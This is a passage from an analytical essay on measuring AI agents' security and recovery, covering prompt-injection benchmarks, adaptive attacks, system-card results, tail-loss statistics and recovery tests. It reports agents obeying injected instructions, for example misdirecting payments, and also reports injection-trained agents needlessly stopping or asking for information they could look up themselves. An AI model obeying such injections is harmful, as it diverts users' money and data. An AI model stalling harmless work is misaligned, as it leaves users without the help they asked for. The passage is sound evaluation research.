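Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, treating the drop as a measure of recovery. They gave six teams of agents tasks in coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation, and made one member of each team unreliable, either by rewriting its role so that it would make subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so their scores are now dated, but other evaluators could easily apply the same reasoning.

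Hierarchical teams, in which a senior agent oversaw others who also talked to each other, lost 5.5 points on average. Teams of equals lost 10.5, and teams that passed work down a line lost 23.7. Huang and colleagues define resilience as the ability to recover from errors, and they use these drops to rank the hierarchical teams as the most resilient. However, they tested only two teams per structure, and those teams also differed in size and instructions.

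The drop doesn't show that any team recovered. If a senior agent receives three versions of an answer and picks a sound one, it has prevented the error from affecting the result. A team has recovered if it builds on the faulty version, notices the problem and goes back. Both cases end with a correct answer, so telling them apart requires reading the messages the agents exchanged. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to a senior agent that sees several versions, which sounds more like robustness than recovery.

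The inserted errors sometimes improved performance, by up to 12.1% for a debating team on text evaluation. In one coding transcript, for example, an agent noticed the inserted bug and asked its colleague to correct it, and the colleague also fixed an older bug that nobody had mentioned. Such gains offset losses in the average, so a small drop doesn't mean that the disturbance left most episodes unchanged.

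The study also uses "recover" to describe points regained by redesigning a team. One coding team's score fell from 76.2 to 43.3 when a member's role was faulty, and reached 75.0 after the researchers let agents challenge one another and added an inspector to correct messages. The redesigned team thus regained 31.7 of the 32.9 lost points, or 96.4%. This comparison of two designs in separate runs shows that the redesign made the team more robust, but it doesn't measure how often a team went wrong and then corrected itself within a run.

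### AgentDojo's three measures

An evaluator has to record whether the attacker achieved its goal as well as whether the agent completed the user's task. AgentDojo does this in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank. It pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to produce the 629 attacked episodes. Ordinary code then checks both outcomes by comparing the data before and after each episode. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because an injection that deceives the agent might deceive the judge too.

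They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present, which is the clean success rate.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked episodes in which the agent solves the user's task "without any adversarial side effects".
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

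An episode in which the agent serves both the user and the attacker doesn't count towards utility under attack, because of the condition about side effects. The second and third measures therefore can't add up to more than 100%.

Later papers have kept the name "utility under attack" but dropped the condition. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) defines it as the share of tasks that the agent completes while an attack is present, although Zhang and Tramèr also worked on AgentDojo. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) and *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) use the same looser definition.

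The difference can be large. Dhouib and colleagues tested Gemma-4-12B, a small open-weight model from Google, on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. With no defence, the model completed 55.5% of the attacked tasks, and the attacks succeeded in 53.4% of episodes. These rates add up to 108.9%, so in at least 8.9% of episodes the agent did what both the user and the attacker wanted. In general, if *a* is the attack success rate, the share *b* of episodes in which both succeed lies between two limits:

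$$\max(0,\; P + a - 1) \;\le\; b \;\le\; \min(P,\; a)$$

For Gemma, *b* can be at most 53.4%. Subtracting *b* from 55.5% gives the share of episodes in which the agent completed the user's task and the attack failed, which could be anywhere from 2.1% to 46.6%. AgentDojo's definition is meant to capture this share, but the two published rates are not enough to calculate it.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by counting four outcomes instead of reporting two rates: the user's task and the attack both succeed, only the task succeeds, only the attack succeeds, or neither does. This requires no extra runs, since the benchmark already checks both goals in every episode. The refund test follows the stricter practice of counting an episode with a wrong payment as a failure, even if the customer also receives the correct refund.

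### From a small drop to safety

An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same episode, so a small drop in performance is poor evidence that attacks are failing. Dhouib and colleagues' results for Gemma on AgentDyn show how widely the size of the drop and the attackers' success can differ. PromptGuard 2 is a filter that checks tool outputs for injections. SecAlign++ and RAISED are methods of training the model to resist them.

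| Defence | Clean success | Success under attack | Drop (points) | Retained performance | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 55.5% | 6.2 | 0.90 | 53.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 34.1% | 25.9 | 0.57 | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 45.6% | 46.2% | −0.6 | 1.01 | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 60.0% | 55.5% | 4.5 | 0.93 | 1.6% |

The undefended model retains 0.90 of its performance, the same as the refund agents, even though more than half of the attacks succeed. It and RAISED both complete 55.5% of tasks under attack, but the attack success rate against RAISED is 1.6%. An operator who compared only task completion under attack would have no reason to prefer either.

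The filter, PromptGuard 2, has the largest drop in the table, so ranking the options by drop would put it below no defence, even though fewer attacks succeed with it. When it suspects an injection, it replaces the whole tool response with a notice, so the agent also loses the legitimate information it needed.

SecAlign++ has the best retained performance because its clean success rate is so low. Dhouib and colleagues found that models trained to distrust tool outputs sometimes stop before finishing a harmless task. In one example, the agent asks the user for a verification code that it could have looked up itself. They trained SecAlign++ for less time than its designers did, and RAISED is their own method, so the table isn't a neutral comparison of the two, but the effect of the baseline doesn't depend on that. Measured against the undefended model's clean rate of 61.7%, SecAlign++ retains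 0.75, while RAISED and the undefended model both retain 0.90. Evaluations of defences should always include this common baseline, because a defence that damages normal work also lowers the clean rate against which its own drop is measured.

The original AgentDojo results show a similar pattern for older models. GPT-4 Turbo lost fewer points under attack than Claude 3 Opus (9.4 versus 14.2), but attacks against it succeeded more often (28.6% versus 11.3%). The difference in success rates is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in drops could be, particularly as the 629 episodes reuse only 97 user tasks. Command-R+ looked safest, with a drop of 0.3 points and an attack success rate of 1.0%, but it solved only a quarter of the tasks even without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection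 works.

With a stronger attacker, task completion can rise instead of dropping. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5-nano completed 80.4% of tasks with no attack. Under six standard attacks it completed between 67% and 70%, and the attacks succeeded at most 1.6% of the time. Under the researchers' own attack it completed 90.2%, and the attack success rate rose to 11.5%. They had optimised this attack over many attempts at each case, partly to leave the user's task intact, which helps explain the rise in completed tasks. A real attacker may well have the same aim, since a user whose task is finished has less reason to look for a problem. The capped score that Rabanser and colleagues use for faults would be 1 here, its maximum.

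A low attack success rate can also mislead when it is reported without the task success rate. In AgentDojo trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded under the standard instructions. The researchers found in the records that the agent had often put off financial actions when the request left out details. To avoid mistaking this inaction for resistance to attacks, they then told the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification.

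Whether such hesitation is a fault depends on the job. Agents are also most vulnerable to attack when requests are vague. In the banking tasks of *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the agent the most freedom, and 13.9% when the request specified everything. An operator could reasonably want the agent to ask before it pays when a request is vague. If so, the evaluator should count the question as a proper handover, and report separately how often the agent hands over clear requests.

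Filters can give the same appearance of security while doing more harm to an agent's normal performance. In *AutoDojo*, DeepSeek-v4-Pro already resisted more than 90% of the fixed attacks without a filter. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of those attacks to 0.0%, but it also cut the model's clean success rate from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the defended agent still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

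The drop under attack is a good measure of one kind of security. Debenedetti and colleagues note that success under attack shows how well an agent withstands denial of service, in which the attacker only wants to stop the work. A large drop is a problem for the operator even if no money is misdirected. For the refund company, the 9-point drop means its clerks must redo 90 more requests in every thousand, and it can plan its staffing accordingly.

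The company can't tell from the drop how many of each agent's 190 failures under attack sent money to a thief. If none did, the failures cost $3,800 in all, less than a single wrong payment.

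## Estimating the worst-case loss

Agents A and B each failed in 190 episodes under attack. Agent A sent no money to the attacker in any of its failed episodes, but agent B paid the refund into the attacker's account in ten of its own.

| Result over 1,000 attacked episodes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refunds | 810 | 810 |
| Failed tasks at $20 | 190 | 180 |
| Wrong payments at $5,000 | 0 | 10 |
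| Average drop | 9 points | 9 points |
| Mean loss per episode | $3.80 | $53.60 |
| Maximum observed loss | $20 | $5,000 |
| Tail loss (worst 1%) | $20 | $5,000 |

Dividing total loss by the number of episodes gives a mean loss of 190 × 20 / 1,000 = $3.80 for A and (180 × 20 + 10 × 5,000) / 1,000 = $53.60 for B. B's failures cost about 14 times as much as A's, although the two agents have the same average drop. B's tail loss is $5,000, five times the operator's cap of $1,000.

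### Maximum loss and tail loss

The maximum observed loss is the largest loss in any single episode of the test. It is easy to explain, but it depends heavily on how long the test runs. If an agent makes a wrong payment once in 1,000 attacked episodes on average, a test of 100 episodes has a 10% chance of catching one, and a test of 5,000 has a 99% chance. The agent therefore looks worse in the longer test, and a developer could improve the figure by testing less. The maximum is also the same whether an agent makes one wrong payment or 200.

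Tail loss avoids much of this by averaging over a stated worst fraction of episodes. To calculate it, the evaluator sorts the *n* losses from the largest, $L_{(1)}$, to the smallest, $L_{(n)}$, chooses a fraction $\alpha$, and averages the first $m = \alpha n$ of them:

$$\text{TL}_\alpha = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L_{(i)}$$

If *m* is not a whole number, the evaluator weights the next-largest loss by the fractional part of *m*. With 250 episodes, *m* is 2.5, so the evaluator adds the two largest losses and half of the third-largest, then divides by 2.5. Risk managers in finance call this quantity expected shortfall.

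They also use a simpler measure, the 99th percentile, which is the loss that 99% of cases do not exceed. It can miss rare, large losses. If B had made nine wrong payments instead of ten, 991 of its episodes would have cost $20 or less, so its 99th percentile would have been $20, the same as A's. Its tail loss would still have been (9 × 5,000 + 20) / 10 = $4,502.

The tail loss also depends on the fraction of episodes it covers. B's tail loss is $5,000 over the worst 1% of episodes, $2,510 over the worst 2% and $518 over the worst 10%, so B would have been under the cap if the operator had used 10%. The operator therefore has to fix both the fraction and the cap in advance. A very small fraction doesn't help, because the worst 0.1% of 1,000 episodes is a single episode, and the tail loss is then just the maximum loss.

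The mean loss separates the two agents in this example, but it wouldn't always. If each of A's 190 failures had cost $282, A's mean loss would have been $53.58, almost the same as B's, while its tail loss would have been only $282. A company that expects thousands of attacks and can easily absorb a $5,000 loss might reasonably care only about the mean. The tail matters more when a single loss does harm that savings elsewhere can't offset, for example to a customer who needed the refund to pay the rent. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability average for a similar reason.

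Both measures describe only attacked episodes. If one request in 1,000 carries an attack, B makes one wrong payment in every 100,000 requests, and using B instead of A costs about five cents more per request. An operator could argue that B is good enough if the attack rate stays at that level. The rate may rise, however, because thieves who find that one attempt in 100 pays out have a good reason to make more attempts.

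### Three meanings of "worst case"

Evaluators use "worst case" to mean the strongest attack they found, the task on which the agent is most vulnerable, or the outcome with the largest loss. These can occur in different episodes. In the refund company, the attack that succeeds most often might only make the agent misstate a delivery date. The most vulnerable task might be a refund to a customer who has really changed banks, because a new account number is normal there. The largest loss is a $5,000 payment to a thief, which might result from an attack that rarely succeeds, on a task the agent usually handles safely.

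These worst cases also need different remedies. Developers can train the agent against the strongest attack, and the company can send the most vulnerable type of request to a clerk. The company can limit the costliest outcome by lowering the amount the agent may refund without approval. This limit also works against attacks that nobody has tested, as long as the harness enforces it correctly.

Tail loss measures how severe the bad outcomes are, but only for the attacks and tasks in the test. The attacker in the refund test can't adapt its text, so B's ten wrong payments show what a fairly weak attacker can achieve.

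To attach costs to outcomes, an operator needs a separate rate for each kind. Developers sometimes publish these rates in a system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces where the danger came from ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With its default rules on when to ask for confirmation, the model caused an unintended outcome in 3.0% of cases overall. The rate was 4.3% for unauthorised transactions, 4.5% for data leaks and 0.0% for destructive actions. A company whose agent makes payments should start from the 4.3% rate rather than the overall 3.0%.

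### Success within k attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again, so evaluators also report success within *k* attempts. This is the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the share is

$$S_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With a success rate of 2% per attempt, an attacker who makes 15 attempts succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. But a 2% average can also hide large differences between scenarios. If the agent always fails in the same 2% of scenarios and never in the others, further attempts gain the attacker nothing, and the success rate within 15 attempts is still 2%. For *N* scenarios with their own success rates $p_s$, the formula becomes

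$$S_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{N} \left[1 - (1-p_s)^k\right]$$

All the agents in this table have the same average rate per attempt:

| How the 2% average arises | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 2% rate | 26% |
| A tenth of scenarios have a 20% rate, the rest 0% | 9.6% |
| One scenario in 50 has a 100% rate, the rest 0% | 2% |

The average rate per attempt is therefore not enough to determine how well an agent resists a persistent attacker. The evaluator has to run several attempts in each scenario and keep each scenario's results separate.

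If the evaluator made *n* attempts in a scenario and *c* succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *k* of them includes at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With four successes in 200 attempts, for example, the chance of at least one success in 15 is 27%. Averaging this figure over the scenarios gives an estimate of $S_k$ that uses all the attempts and doesn't depend on their order. The method suits fixed attacks but not an attacker who learns from each failure, because that attacker's later attempts are better than the earlier ones. In that case, the evaluator should count the scenarios in which at least one of the first *k* attempts succeeded.

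### Fixed and revised attacks

Work on browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for a user, clearly shows how much an attacker gains by learning. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected prompt injections, most of them from real websites, and tested seven models on 1,024 tasks. They first tried each injection unchanged. If it failed, they revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, making up to 64 attempts per task in total.

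The fixed injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00% of tasks, and the revised ones on 30.66 to 95.41%. The table's "Expected" column gives the success rate within 64 attempts if every attempt on every task succeeded independently at the fixed injection's rate. The last two columns split the revised attacks' results by the attacker's goal, which was either to change the agent's answer or to make the agent change something in an application.

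| Model | Fixed injection | Expected within 64 | Actual within 64 | Answer only | Change in an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% | 40.57% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% | 81.43% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.81% | 86.00% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% | 96.86% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% | 98.00% | 82.13% |
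| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% | 96.86% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.41% | 97.00% | 91.41% |

Neither the fixed rate nor the independence formula predicts the outcome. Kimi K2 had one of the lowest rates against fixed injections but the highest against revised ones, because the revisions made later attempts far more effective than the original. Sonnet 5 did much better than the formula predicts, so it must have resisted repeated attempts on many tasks. A buyer who chose between these two models based on the fixed injections would have picked Kimi K2, which is the worse choice for any setting with a determined attacker.

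The fixed rate is still useful because it estimates how well the models handle injections already in circulation. Chen and colleagues gathered most of their injections between September 2025 and September 2026 from pages that a deployed browser agent had read. The revised attacks represent an attacker who targets a particular agent and can observe its responses.

Attacks that only had to change Sonnet 5's answer succeeded five times as often as those that had to change an application, which succeeded 7.90% of the time. A false answer can do serious harm if the user relies on it, but for an operator who worries mainly about payments or deleted files, the 7.90% is more relevant than the overall success rate of 30.66%.

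The attacks succeeded against all seven models on 284 of the tasks (27.73%). If the models' weaknesses had been unrelated, the success rates would imply only about 127 such tasks. Sonnet 5 failed on about 314 tasks, and on nine in ten of these, all the other models failed too. Part of the overlap arises because changing an answer was easier than changing an application, whichever model was attacked. Even so, some tasks seem dangerous for almost any current agent, and switching models would not make them safe.

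### Repeated attempts in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, both published in September 2026, report results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Its roughly 1,800 attacks, taken from public competitions, are designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. Gray Swan does not adapt the attacks to the model under test, so "within 15 attempts" means 15 existing attacks.

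| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | not given | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | not given | 27.0% |

Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's general filters, which pass some requests to an older model, but without Anthropic's dedicated safeguards against prompt injection. The attack sets also differed slightly, so the comparison between the two companies' models is rough.

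Even the 1.0% for Fable 5.1 is an average across different kinds of work. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded in 4.1% of scenarios where the agent operated a computer through its screen, in 0.3% of coding scenarios, and in none of those where it used other tools.

The score also depends on which attacks are in the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic's earlier card for Opus 5 gave attack success rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5 within 15 attempts. In September, both rates were more than twice as high. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and had started to include the replies of the older model that takes over some requests.

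In OpenAI's own internal test, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of individual injection attempts. If every attempt in Gray Swan's benchmark had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, not 8.5%. The most likely explanation is that Gray Swan's attacks are stronger, since the company tends to select those that work on several models. A developer who published only the internal figure would make the same model look much safer.

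Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against attackers that improve their attacks between attempts, and against fixed browser attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. In each cell of this table, the percentage is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the fraction shows how many scenarios had at least one success.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
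|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26%; 31/40 | 2.05%; 18/40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38/40 | 12.80%; 36/40 |
| Operating a computer by screen | 200 | 0.07%; 2/14 | 0.07%; 2/14 |
| Browser, fixed attacks | 10 | 2.64%; 10/110 | 0%; 0/110 |

In the coding and screen tests, the safeguards inspect what the tools return before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second filter also blocks dangerous actions.

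If the 200 attempts per scenario had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the 2.05% in the first row would imply at least one success in about 98% of scenarios. The actual share was 45%, so the successes were concentrated in some scenarios while the rest had none. Against the stronger attacker, the safeguards reduced the number of successful attempts by more than three quarters but protected only two more of the 40 scenarios, which makes little difference to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

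The stronger attacker also changed the ranking of the models. With safeguards on, the earlier attacker succeeded in 0.39% of attempts against Opus 5 and 2.05% against Fable 5.1, while the stronger attacker succeeded in 18.21% and 12.80%, respectively.

In Fable 5.1's coding tests, a filter for cybersecurity content sent most requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the results depend heavily on whether the evaluator counts that model as part of the system. Without the injection safeguards, the stronger attacker succeeded only on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and never on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published rates are the right ones for the product, because customers receive the older model's replies too, but they are little evidence of how well Fable 5.1 itself resists attacks.

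Agents that operate a computer by screen have become considerably more resistant to attack since early 2026. VentureBeat reported that, in Anthropic's February tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, compared with 2 out of 14 for Fable 5.1. The attackers may have differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Fable 5.1 is also not the newest model in its line. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the next system card in November.

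### A budget for the attacker

Given enough attempts, some attacker will probably get through to any agent, and the 38 coding scenarios out of 40 suggest that it may not take many. A worst-case test should therefore state the attacker's budget and report how success grows with it. Otherwise, the result could reflect only how long the testers kept going. OpenAI reports results this way for jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model into giving harmful help. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all *n*. Two agents that would both fail eventually can still differ greatly at 15 attempts, and an operator can act on that difference.

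Besides the number of attempts, the budget should specify whether the attacker can practise on the same tasks beforehand and whether they risk being caught. Anthropic calls its own assumptions deliberately permissive because its attackers prepare on the test scenarios and then make many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they face, and every failed attempt gives the defenders a chance to notice them. In BrowseSafe++, too, the researchers reset the simulated environment before each attempt, so a failure never alerted anyone.

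However, an attacker doesn't have to make all the attempts on one target. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each email has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluation that allows one attempt per target is therefore realistic for a single customer, but it allows far too few attempts for a company that serves all of them.

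The refund company could base its attempt budget on its own controls. If it blocks a customer's account after three suspicious attachments, and a thief can plausibly open 20 accounts, the agents should face 60 attempts. A limit on the total that the agent can refund in a day would also cap the daily loss, however many attempts succeeded.

### Bounds for rare events

B's tail loss rests on ten episodes, and A's on the absence of any wrong payment. With so few events, chance can have a large effect, and evaluators should report a confidence bound next to the result. Suppose that a test of *n* independent episodes produces no harmful event. The highest true rate *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

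$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 episodes without an event, the true rate could still be about 1%. A made no wrong payments in 1,000 episodes, but its true rate of wrong payments could still be 0.3%. At that rate, its tail loss would be $1,514, over the $1,000 cap. A passes on its observed results, but the test was too short to show with 95% confidence that its true tail loss is below the cap.

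A stays under the cap only if its true rate of wrong payments is below about 0.197%. To show this, the operator would need roughly 1,520 attacked episodes with no wrong payments, or about 2,400 with one. The operator can already conclude that B exceeds the cap, because its ten wrong payments give a 95% interval of 0.48 to 1.83% for the true rate, and even the lower end implies a tail loss of about $2,410.

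The same calculation applies to the perfect scores in system cards. If no attack succeeds in 110 browser scenarios, up to 2.7% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The Decoder wrote that Opus 5 may have solved the problem after a test with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but that result is compatible with an attack success rate of 2.3%.

Repeating attempts within a scenario doesn't tighten these bounds much. Anthropic made 1,100 browser attempts, but repeated attempts in the same scenario are not independent trials. If an agent either always resists or always fails in each scenario, 300 attempts across 30 scenarios provide only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. The result for Fable 5.1 in the screen tests, 2 scenarios out of 14, has a 95% interval of about 2 to 43%, even though it comes from 2,800 attempts.

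An evaluator can learn more from a limited number of episodes by running more of the risky ones. If 5% of the refund company's requests involve a changed bank account, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 of them. The evaluator could instead run 500 such requests and 500 others, calculate the rate of wrong payments in each group, and combine the two rates with weights of 5% and 95%. If nearly all wrong payments come from requests with changed accounts, this gives a much more precise estimate from the same 1,000 episodes.

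A bound covers only the kinds of attacks and situations included in the test, no matter how many episodes are run. OpenAI describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra, while working on very hard hacking exercises, never attacked either of two services that the testers had planted outside the assigned target. OpenAI notes that this zero rate does not establish that the model would respect every limit on its authority elsewhere. Likewise, even 100,000 episodes with the refund test's fixed texts would give the operator no bound on what A would do when a thief revises the text after each refusal.

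## Testing whether an agent recovers

Agents A and B both complete 81% of their attacked requests, but this figure doesn't show whether either of them ever recovered from anything. Let *d* be the share of episodes that go off course, $s_{\text{on}}$ the success rate in episodes that stay on course, and $s_{\text{off}}$ the success rate in those that don't. The overall success rate under disturbance is then

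$$P = (1-d)\,s_{\text{on}} + d\,s_{\text{off}}$$

If an attack sends an agent off course in 10% of episodes, and the agent completes 90% of the other episodes but none of the ones where it went off course, *P* is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If the attack sends a second agent off course in every episode and that agent still completes 81% of them, *P* is also 81%. *P* is therefore the same for an agent that never recovers and one that recovers 81% of the time.

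*AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which tests language models that control robots directly, reports these parts separately. On RoboDojo, one of its 12 benchmarks, 62% of the successful episodes contained at least one failed action. The agents succeeded in 63% of episodes with no failed action, 34% of those with one or two, and 9% of those with more. On another benchmark, StationeryBench, every episode contained a failed action, so any success required recovering from one.

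An agent can also complete a task without repairing an earlier error. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) started agents from a point just after an error. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the agents completed the task in 84 runs, but in 40 of these the original error, such as a duplicate payment, was still there at the end.

To measure recovery, the evaluator has to identify the episodes that went off course and count how many of them returned to an acceptable condition:

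$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{episodes that went off course and returned}}{\text{episodes that went off course}}$$

Researchers disagree about what counts as recovery. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a scenario in which patient registration breaks down in an emergency department. Under its coding rules, an agent recovers if it retries or finds a workable alternative, such as taking the patient's name verbally and storing the data locally, but not if it hands the problem to a person. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, also count stopping as recovery if the fault has made the task impossible. Dokme and colleagues require the agent to correct the error and finish the task, and to tell the user about the error if there is a user. The refund operator requires records, permissions and pending refunds to be correct, so an agent that repairs all three and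 then hands the request to a clerk has recovered without completing the task.

### Unequal cases

The operator of the refund agents counts an episode as off course once a false account number gets into a record or a pending refund.

| Result over 1,000 attacked episodes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| False account number entered | 100 | 40 |
| All errors corrected within ten minutes | 90 | 30 |
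| Recovery rate | 90% | 75% |
| Errors left uncorrected | 10 | 10 |

Agent A just meets the operator's minimum of 90%, and agent B misses it. In its ten uncorrected episodes, A cancelled the refund but left the false number in the customer's record. B's ten uncorrected episodes are the ones in which it made a wrong payment.

B made far fewer errors than A, which may be why it seems worse at recovering. Suppose A went wrong on all 40 of the requests that B got wrong and, like B, corrected 30 of them. Suppose A also went wrong on 60 requests that B handled without error, and corrected all 60. The two agents then recover equally often from the errors they share, and A's higher recovery rate comes entirely from attacks that B resisted. An agent can therefore raise its recovery rate by falling for easy attacks and then correcting the resulting errors.

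One remedy is to compare agents only on the cases where both went wrong. This can leave few cases. If an agent corrects 30 errors out of 40, the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate is 59 to 87%. Another remedy is to start every agent from the same error. In either case, evaluators should also report the share of all episodes with an uncorrected error, which is 1% for both A and B.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used a different condition. It ran each of 12 business workflows, such as a subscription renewal or a wire transfer, in pairs with the same random seed, once without a fault and once with one. In the main experiment's faulted runs, the requested change went through but the confirmation was lost, as with the timeout in the invoice example. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.54% of the clean runs. When the clean run succeeded, they also succeeded in 46.72%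 of the paired faulted runs.

This condition removes tasks that the agent couldn't do anyway. In this experiment, however, the result equals the retained performance, which is the success rate under the fault divided by the clean success rate, because every success under the fault came from a pair whose clean run had also succeeded.

Sah and colleagues also tested whether differences between cases could explain their results. In a later experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the harness simply repeated failed calls. The recovery rate was 78.44% when the fault came before the call's change took effect and 21.48% when it came afterwards. Repeating a payment, for example, is safe if the first attempt never reached the bank but creates a duplicate if it did. On the 743 trials whose clean runs had succeeded in both experiments, the rates were 79.00% and 21.67%, so differences between cases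 explain almost none of the gap.

### Starting from a failed history

An evaluation can give every agent the same problem by having each one take over from another agent's failed attempt. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from Letta, a company that builds long-lived agents, applies this method to Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini first attempted the tasks from a clean start, and Letta kept only the failed attempts. Letta then gave five stronger models the files and other changes left from those attempts, along with a record of gpt-4o-mini's actions, and tested whether they could complete the tasks.

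The five models averaged 26.3% on the original Terminal-Bench and 11.2% when they started from the failed attempts, a 57% relative decrease. Their ranking also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on the original tasks, at 34.8%, but came third when starting from the failed attempts. GPT-5 scored only 20.2% on the original tasks but ranked first in recovery. GPT-4.1 recovered much less well than o4-mini, which had the lowest original score.

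Some of the decrease probably comes from the choice of tasks. Letta kept only the tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed, which removed the ones easy enough for it to solve. If gpt-4o-mini had solved 10% of the tasks, and the other five models could solve those too, their average on the remaining tasks would have been (26.3 − 10) / 90 = 18.1% even from a clean start. The right baseline for the recovery scores is the models' clean-start scores on the retained tasks.

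Harder tasks don't explain GPT-5's rise as easily, since they should lower every model's score. They could still raise its rank if its clean successes were mostly on hard tasks and Claude's were mostly on easy ones. GPT-5's clean score may also have been unusually low. The conference abstract of *Recovery-Bench* describes the model as underperforming "in our clean settings", so something in that set-up may have held it back. The change of rank is a good reason to test recovery directly, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5 is especially good at recovering.

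The best evidence that failed histories do harm comes from another comparison, in which the researchers gave the models the altered environment alone, with a summary of the earlier actions, or with the full record. Performance was below the clean level with the environment alone, lower with the summary, and lowest with the full record. Task difficulty can't explain the last two decreases, because the task and the files stayed the same. Letta calls the effect "context pollution", meaning that old mistakes in the model's input mislead it.

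But the history came from another model, which may affect results even if the history contains no mistakes. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) let one model finish a conversation that another had started, and found that the switch could change results by −8 to +13 percentage points. To separate this effect from that of the mistakes, evaluators could also start agents from successful partial histories written by the same weaker model. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) instead restarts failed runs of computer-operating agents from several earlier steps of the same run. This keeps the task fixed while varying how much of the failed attempt the agent inherits. Since it counts success within up to five continuations, a fair baseline would also allow five fresh attempts.

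### Errors with a known repair

A failed history can contain many errors, or one that nobody could undo, so Dokme and colleagues selected individual errors and tried to establish whether each could be repaired. Ten open-weight models produced 4,568 episodes in three environments: AppWorld, τ²-bench (a customer-service benchmark) and BFCL (a benchmark of tool calls). From these, the researchers chose 129 errors, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored the exact state after each error and let up to 12 models continue from it.

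The researchers had demonstrated a repair for 57 of the 129 errors by carrying it out. They had proved from the environment's code that another 15 could not be repaired, and they didn't know whether the remaining 57 could be. No model corrected any of the 15 unrepairable errors, which a test without these labels would have counted as failures to recover.

Each model was tested on each error with four levels of help. The percentages in the table are shares of all runs, including those with impossible errors.

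| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol corrects the error | GPT-6.1-sol fully recovers | All models correct the error | All models fully recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
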